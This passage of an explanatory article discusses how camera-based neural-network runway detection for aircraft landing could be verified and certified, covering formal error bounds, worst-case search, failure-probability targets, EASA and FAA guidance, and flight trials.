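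In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) bound the error in the pose itself. Their program uses only geometry to draw the exact black-and-white image of a flat marking from any camera position. They ran their pose network on more than five million such images, one for each point of a grid of poses, and recorded the largest error. Two constants limit how much the image can change between grid points and how much the network's estimate can change with the image.

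For a set of runway markings scaled down to 0.3 by 0.1 m, the position bound was

1,963 mm + 50 mm × (1 + 0.40 × 1) ≈ 2,033 mm

The first number is the largest error on the grid, 50 mm is the grid spacing, and 0.40 and 1 are the two constants. The proof therefore adds little to the largest measured error. But the camera was only 1.2 to 4 m from the markings, so the guaranteed upper bound on the error is half the largest distance. If the bound grew in proportion to distance, it would be about 140 m for an aircraft 280 m away. The median error was much smaller, at 128 mm.

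A standard geometric solver had a median error of 23 mm on the same markings but found no acceptable pose in 11% of cases. The network always produced an estimate, with a known limit on its error.

The guarantee holds only if the markings are fully visible and the black-and-white camera image differs from the ideal drawing by no more than a limited number of pixels. In fog or glare, the far markings could vanish when the camera image is converted to black and white. The image may then exceed that limit, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

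### Searching for the worst case

A proof gives an upper bound on the worst error, while a search gives a lower bound, because any error it finds can occur. Theau and Ducoffe searched over rotation and contrast with an algorithm that divides the permitted range into rectangles, tests a point in each and subdivides those that might contain the worst error. Their search covered contrast changes of up to 40%, far larger than the 0.5% for which Cohen and colleagues have proofs.

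Within two seconds per image, the rectangle search reached the median error of over 1,000 m mentioned earlier, while a common method that follows the steepest increase in error got stuck at about 500 m. An engineer who used only the second method would have underestimated the worst-case error by about half.

After ten rounds, the rectangle search had narrowed the area of interest to less than 20% of the range. Theau and Ducoffe describe the remainder as mathematically safe, but the algorithm only sets it aside and may return to it later. Proving it safe would require a known limit on how fast the error can change, and no such limit exists where the network switches from one candidate runway to another, because the position then jumps. Theau and Ducoffe propose using the search to find small critical regions and then applying formal verification there.

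### Why fog and night remain outside both kinds of guarantee

| Method | Assumptions | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless tests | Independent approaches with the same mix of conditions as in service | The average failure rate |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable calibration and service images | The average share of detected runways that lie entirely inside the box |
| Formal proof | A complete mathematical description of the change | Every permitted change to one particular image |
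| Worst-case search | A realistic way to alter the image | The largest error found so far |

The statistical methods lack labelled images of landing approaches in fog and at night. Engineers could calibrate the margins separately for each condition, but 95% coverage would require at least 79 independent foggy images, and the frames from a single landing may be equivalent to only about two independent images. Even 79 independent images from one airport in one winter might not represent fog elsewhere.

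A formal proof about fog needs a formula for how fog changes the image, not a sample of foggy landings. The contrast law is a possible starting point, because it can be used to calculate each pixel's brightness from the visibility and the distance. Suppose the fog has a brightness of 200 and a patch of asphalt 3 km away has a brightness of 60 in clear air. When visibility falls to 5 km, the patch brightens to 177, a change of 117 levels. This is more than 200 times the half-level change for which VerifIoU had proofs on the whole set.

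Engineers could divide the range of fog densities into a few hundred narrow steps and verify the network on each one separately. That might work for uniform fog on a single image. But if the density can vary independently across five patches of the image, 100 steps per patch give 10 billion combinations. The proof can also succeed only if the network is accurate in fog.

Night is harder to describe, because no simple formula turns a daytime image into a night one with runway lamps, glare and saturated pixels. A proof could use rendered night images, but it would apply only to images that the renderer can produce.

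Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose they pick 300 independent images at random from the ODD and prove for each that the IoU stays above 0.5 in uniform fog down to a visibility of 5 km. By the 3 / n rule, they could be 95% confident that the same holds for at least 99% of the images in that domain. They would still need images from actual foggy approaches to check whether the formula describes real fog accurately.

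## What certification asks for and what evidence exists

To get a landing system certified, its maker has to convince a regulator that dangerous failures are rare enough, with stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. No practical test can show that a neural network meets the strictest limit, so the safety case also has to draw on the rest of the aircraft, the crew and the way engineers developed the network.

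### How severity sets the required probability

Regulators in Europe and the United States set the same probability limits for large airliners. The examples show where failures of a camera-based landing system might fall:

| Severity | Possible example | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The camera drops out near the ground and the crew has to go around | 10⁻⁵ |
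| Hazardous | A wrong position steers the aircraft off its path, and the crew recovers with little height to spare | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | A wrong position steers the aircraft into the ground | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from old accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

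By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with 95% confidence takes 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Valentin and colleagues put airline traffic at about 40 million flights a year. If each flight lasts two hours, every airliner in the world would have to fly with the system for more than 37 years, and engineers could not retrain the network in that time.

Automatic landing systems also have to meet limits on where the aircraft touches down. Under EASA's all-weather rules, the probability of landing less than 60 m past the threshold must not exceed one in a million, averaged over all expected conditions. The limit rises to one in 100,000 when one variable, such as wind, stays at its worst permitted value. This second limit prevents good results on many calm days from masking poor performance in strong wind. If EASA applied it to visibility, a camera system would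 have to meet it at the lowest visibility its operating limits allow.

Manufacturers show compliance with these landing limits mainly through simulation, which they check against a smaller number of real landings. This works because engineers have good models of wind, radio beams and aircraft motion. For a camera system, the simulator would also have to produce realistic images, and researchers have not yet shown that a system's error rate on rendered images predicts its error rate in flight.

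Testing doesn't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for ordinary software either. Instead, engineers trace each part of the code to a written requirement and check it, with more checks for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. They can't do this for a neural network, because its individual weights don't correspond to requirements. EASA therefore wants learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to show that a trained model meets its requirements. These activities include choosing the data, training and testing the model, and converting it into aircraft software.

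### Sharing the burden with other instruments and the crew

A landing system needs a less reliable network if a catastrophe also requires something else to fail. Suppose a catastrophic outcome may occur on at most one landing in a billion. With invented failure rates for the other equipment, the camera would have to meet these limits:

| How the aircraft uses the camera | What else has to go wrong | Acceptable rate of wrong camera positions | Flawless landings needed to show it |
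|---|---|---|---|
| As the only guidance | Nothing | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| As a backup | The other guidance is lost (1 landing in 1,000) | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Compared with independent guidance | The other guidance is wrong in the same way (1 in 10 million) | 1 in 100 | 300 |

In the last arrangement, the system stops using the camera whenever the two positions disagree, so a wrong camera position is dangerous only if the other guidance has a matching error. A few hundred independent landings could provide enough evidence for the required rate.

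Using the camera as a backup is harder to justify, although Theau and Ducoffe have this use in mind. When satellite signals and ILS are unavailable, there is no independent position to compare with the camera's estimate. Jamming also tends to affect one region for a long time. An airline based there might lose satellite guidance on one landing in ten, which would tighten the requirement on the camera to one in 100 million.

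These figures hold only if the failures are independent. A clock fault that delayed both positions by the same amount on one landing in a million would alone exceed the target by a factor of 1,000.

The crew can also catch errors in clear daylight, when pilots can see the runway and notice that a position is wrong. In fog they may have only the instruments, and near the ground they have only seconds to react. EASA (2026), in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, warns that users may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The company has to show that the pilot's role is realistic, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override the system.

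The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A network that outputs runway corners meets this demand only in part, because a pilot or an investigator can compare the corners with the image but can't follow the calculation that produced them.

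### What EASA has published

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A display that outlines the runway for the pilot would probably be Level 1, and an automatic landing system that the pilot supervises would probably be Level 2.

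EASA's main technical guidance on AI is its concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

EASA has applied its first two concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an applicant must meet to obtain a certificate for a particular design. The papers themselves do not bind the industry.

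Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which is not yet binding. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the proposal in September.

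NPA 2025-07 is also general. EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 that will apply the framework to separate fields of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). Makers of landing systems therefore know roughly what kind of evidence EASA expects, but no final rule states how much is enough for a runway detector.

### The industry standard and the FAA

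Aviation companies are writing a more detailed process standard through two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, which call it ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. The working group moved its target date from December 2025 to 30 June 2026.

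Even after publication, such a standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it part of a rule. A regulator can also accept it as one way to comply with existing rules. For example, the FAA accepted an industry standard for small aeroplanes as a way to comply with 65 sections of its requirements. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* notes that manufacturers may still propose other methods.

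The expectations of EASA and the draft standard overlap. The table draws on EASA's paper from September 2026 and on a description of the draft by Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*:

| Subject | EASA | Draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | State the limits of use and what the system should not be used for | Define the conditions for the whole system first, then for the learned part |
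| Data | Explain how the data were chosen and labelled, and show that they are representative | Cover the full range of each condition in the specified proportions, and link the data to the ODD |
| Robustness | Give evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | Identify outliers, edge cases and novel inputs, and treat them separately |

EASA's 2024 guidance covers monitoring of the network's input, output and internal representation of the scene. The agency's September paper adds monitoring after the system enters service, to detect falling performance and changes in the data. Cappi and colleagues describe only the data process in the draft standard, which does not cover in-flight checks.

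The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap is a plan that doesn't bind applicants, and it contains no specific tests for ODD coverage, representative data, robustness or monitoring. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes FAA guidance as still in development. Until that guidance is ready, an applicant in the United States has to meet the existing safety rules and agree with the FAA on how to show compliance.

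### From an operating condition to a data requirement

Before engineers can test a network against a phrase such as "good visibility", they have to turn it into something they can measure in an image. Cappi and colleagues worked through this process for the first LARD dataset.

The researchers began with the aircraft's position and attitude, which defined the approach cone. They then added conditions the detector needs, such as standard threshold markings and a fully visible runway. Finally, they looked for image properties that correspond to these conditions. For example, they represented weather as a range of contrast and brightness, with a stated distribution within that range. The distribution may differ between airports because weather varies by location, as it does between Toulouse and Montreal.

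A limit at one stage can force a change at an earlier one. Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic nights, so the team restricted the whole system's ODD to clear daylight. They did not consider this restriction critical, but it was based on the image generator's limits rather than an airline's needs. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render both, and called the restriction obsolete. They left the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work, so it is still unclear whether the simulator's weather is realistic enough.

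Cappi and colleagues also sorted the visual evidence for a runway by how much a detector should depend on it. The runway's shape and main markings are primary. Tyre marks help but are secondary, because some runways have few. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. The last group is evidence that rules out a runway, such as cars or a central barrier, which identify a motorway. Haze would hide many of these small details first, leaving a pale strip that could be a runway or a motorway.

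### Following visibility through the process

A worked example can continue this method for visibility. Suppose paint and asphalt differ by 100 brightness steps in clear air, and the network needs at least 8 steps at the far corners of a 3 km runway. The contrast law then gives the greatest distance from the threshold at which the system could work:

| Visibility | Greatest distance from the threshold | Time to the threshold at 70 m/s |
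|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.2 km | 17 s |
| 7 km | 2.9 km | 41 s |
| 10 km | 5.4 km | 78 s |

If the crew needs the system for at least a minute before the threshold, a visibility of 7 km is too low. The designers might therefore set the minimum visibility at 10 km and let the system start 5.4 km out. For a longer runway, they would have to shorten that starting distance or raise the minimum visibility.

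Because of this limit, the training and test sets need images with runway contrast from 8 to 100 steps, in the proportions airlines will encounter. Past weather reports can't supply these proportions, because routine airport reports outside the United States give any visibility of 10 km or more as a single value. Engineers would have to install better instruments or measure the contrast in recorded images.

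The tests should include many approaches close to the visibility limit, because an average over all permitted conditions would mostly reflect clear air. To show a failure rate below 1% near the limit, engineers need about 300 independent approaches without a failure. Showing this for every combination of three kinds of light, wet or dry runway, and asphalt or concrete would take 12 groups, or 3,600 approaches. Engineers also have to test in slightly worse visibility, because it can fall after the last report. At 8 km visibility, the far corners of the runway would keep only 4 steps of contrast when the aircraft is 5.4 km from the threshold.

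In flight, a monitor could measure the brightness difference across the predicted runway edges and reject the image if the difference is below 8 steps. This check works only if the detector has found the runway, because a high-contrast taxiway would also pass, so the crew would also need a current visibility report and a comparison with other guidance. After the system enters service, the airline could record the contrast on every approach. If hazy images became more common than in the test data, the engineers would know that the original average no longer applied.

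### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Experts can set a limit for visibility alone, but it is harder to set limits for combinations of conditions. Visibility of 10 km might be acceptable with the sun behind the aircraft but too low with the sun ahead. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions instead. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) bases its description of an aeronautical ODD on data rather than on scenarios, the common approach for cars.

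In the 2026 method, each recorded condition xᵢ supports nearby conditions. With only one parameter, its support for a new condition x is

αᵢ = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

where σᵢ sets how far the support reaches. The method combines the support from all records into one score:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ... (1 − α_N)

A condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers choose this threshold using a separate set of records and the rate of wrongly excluded conditions they will accept.

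Suppose there are records at visibilities of 10, 15 and 20 km, each with a reach of 2 km, and the score threshold for the ODD is 0.5. A visibility of 12 km scores 0.73 and is inside the ODD, while 6 km scores 0.14 and is outside it.

Engineers can also enter conditions that must stay outside the ODD. If they add 9 km, which at first scores 0.88, the method shortens the reach of the record at 10 km until the score at 9 km is low enough. With a maximum score of 0.3, the reach shrinks from 2 km to about 0.64 km. The score at 12 km then falls to 0.33, so 12 km also drops out of the ODD, although nothing went wrong there. More records between 10 and 15 km could bring it back.

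The method gives the same result whatever order the engineers put the data in, which makes the result easier to audit. But it covers only recorded parameters. If the records include visibility but not the sun's position, the method can't exclude glare. It also treats a recorded condition as acceptable because the engineers classified it that way, so they still need labelled images to show that the detector works in that condition.

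### What has flown and what regulators have approved

An early worked example comes from the FAA and Daedalean, the Swiss company whose three-stage design Cappi and colleagues also used. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) examines a backup system for small aircraft that lose satellite navigation. The system used a forward-looking camera to guide the aircraft to hard-surfaced runways in daytime visual conditions. The project combined test flights with a trial of the learning assurance process that Daedalean had developed with EASA.

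The study showed how a company could organise its evidence for a regulator and run the system on a real aircraft. Its flights were far too few to show that the probability of failure was small. The design covered only daytime visual conditions, so the study did not show how the network would perform in fog or at night. It also did not show how much low sun or haze the network could tolerate within those daytime conditions.

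Airbus has flown vision-based landings with a much larger aircraft, an A350-1000. It made more than 500 test flights in the ATTOL project, which ended in 2020. About 450 of these collected video, and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings were flawless and independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. In 2023, Airbus tested automatic landing and diversion in a second project, DragonFly, which, like ATTOL, was a demonstration and not a certified product.

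As far as public records show, neither EASA nor the FAA had approved a neural network that computes an airliner's landing position from camera images by early October 2026. Pilots using the enhanced flight vision systems now in service still have to find the runway themselves. Garmin's emergency landing system, which the FAA first approved in 2020, lands a small aircraft automatically if the pilot can't, but it uses satellite navigation instead of a camera. Cockpit AI still tends to be advisory. One finalist in a September 2026 EASA competition helps crews organise information and compare options. Ryan reports that its maker describes the pilot as the decision-maker.

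### Whether to start in clear daylight

Starting with pilot assistance in clear daylight has practical advantages. Most training images show these conditions, and the pilot can see the runway and ignore a wrong cue. The system can also collect evidence without controlling the aircraft. On each approach, it would store its position estimate beside the one from ILS or satellite navigation, which would give engineers a reference to compare it with, without hand-labelling.

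The camera could record in bad weather too, even if the crew may not use its output. An airline with 1,000 approaches a day flies 365,000 a year. If 1% take place in visibility below 1.5 km, it would record 3,650 of these a year. But many would share the same fog. If each foggy day at an airport accounts for 20 of them on average, the recordings contain only about 180 independent cases, enough to show a failure rate below about 1.6%. Engineers could run a retrained network on the recorded images, provided they had not trained it on those images.

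One objection to limiting landing assistance to clear daylight is that it would bring airlines little benefit, because pilots can already land by eye and airlines mostly use automatic landing in poor visibility. Years of good results in sunshine would not show that the network works in fog. At the lowest visibility limits, an ordinary camera also receives too little contrast, and more experience with it can't fix that. Landing in such weather would require infrared or radar, and the network for that sensor would need its own training data and tests.

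Two clear-weather uses have a larger benefit. A camera could guide an aircraft to a runway without ILS while satellite signals are jammed, or land it after the pilot has become incapacitated. The pilot can still check the result in the first case, but nobody on board can in the second. Because the alternative may then be a crash, a regulator could reasonably accept a higher failure rate for that emergency than for a system that airlines use on every flight.
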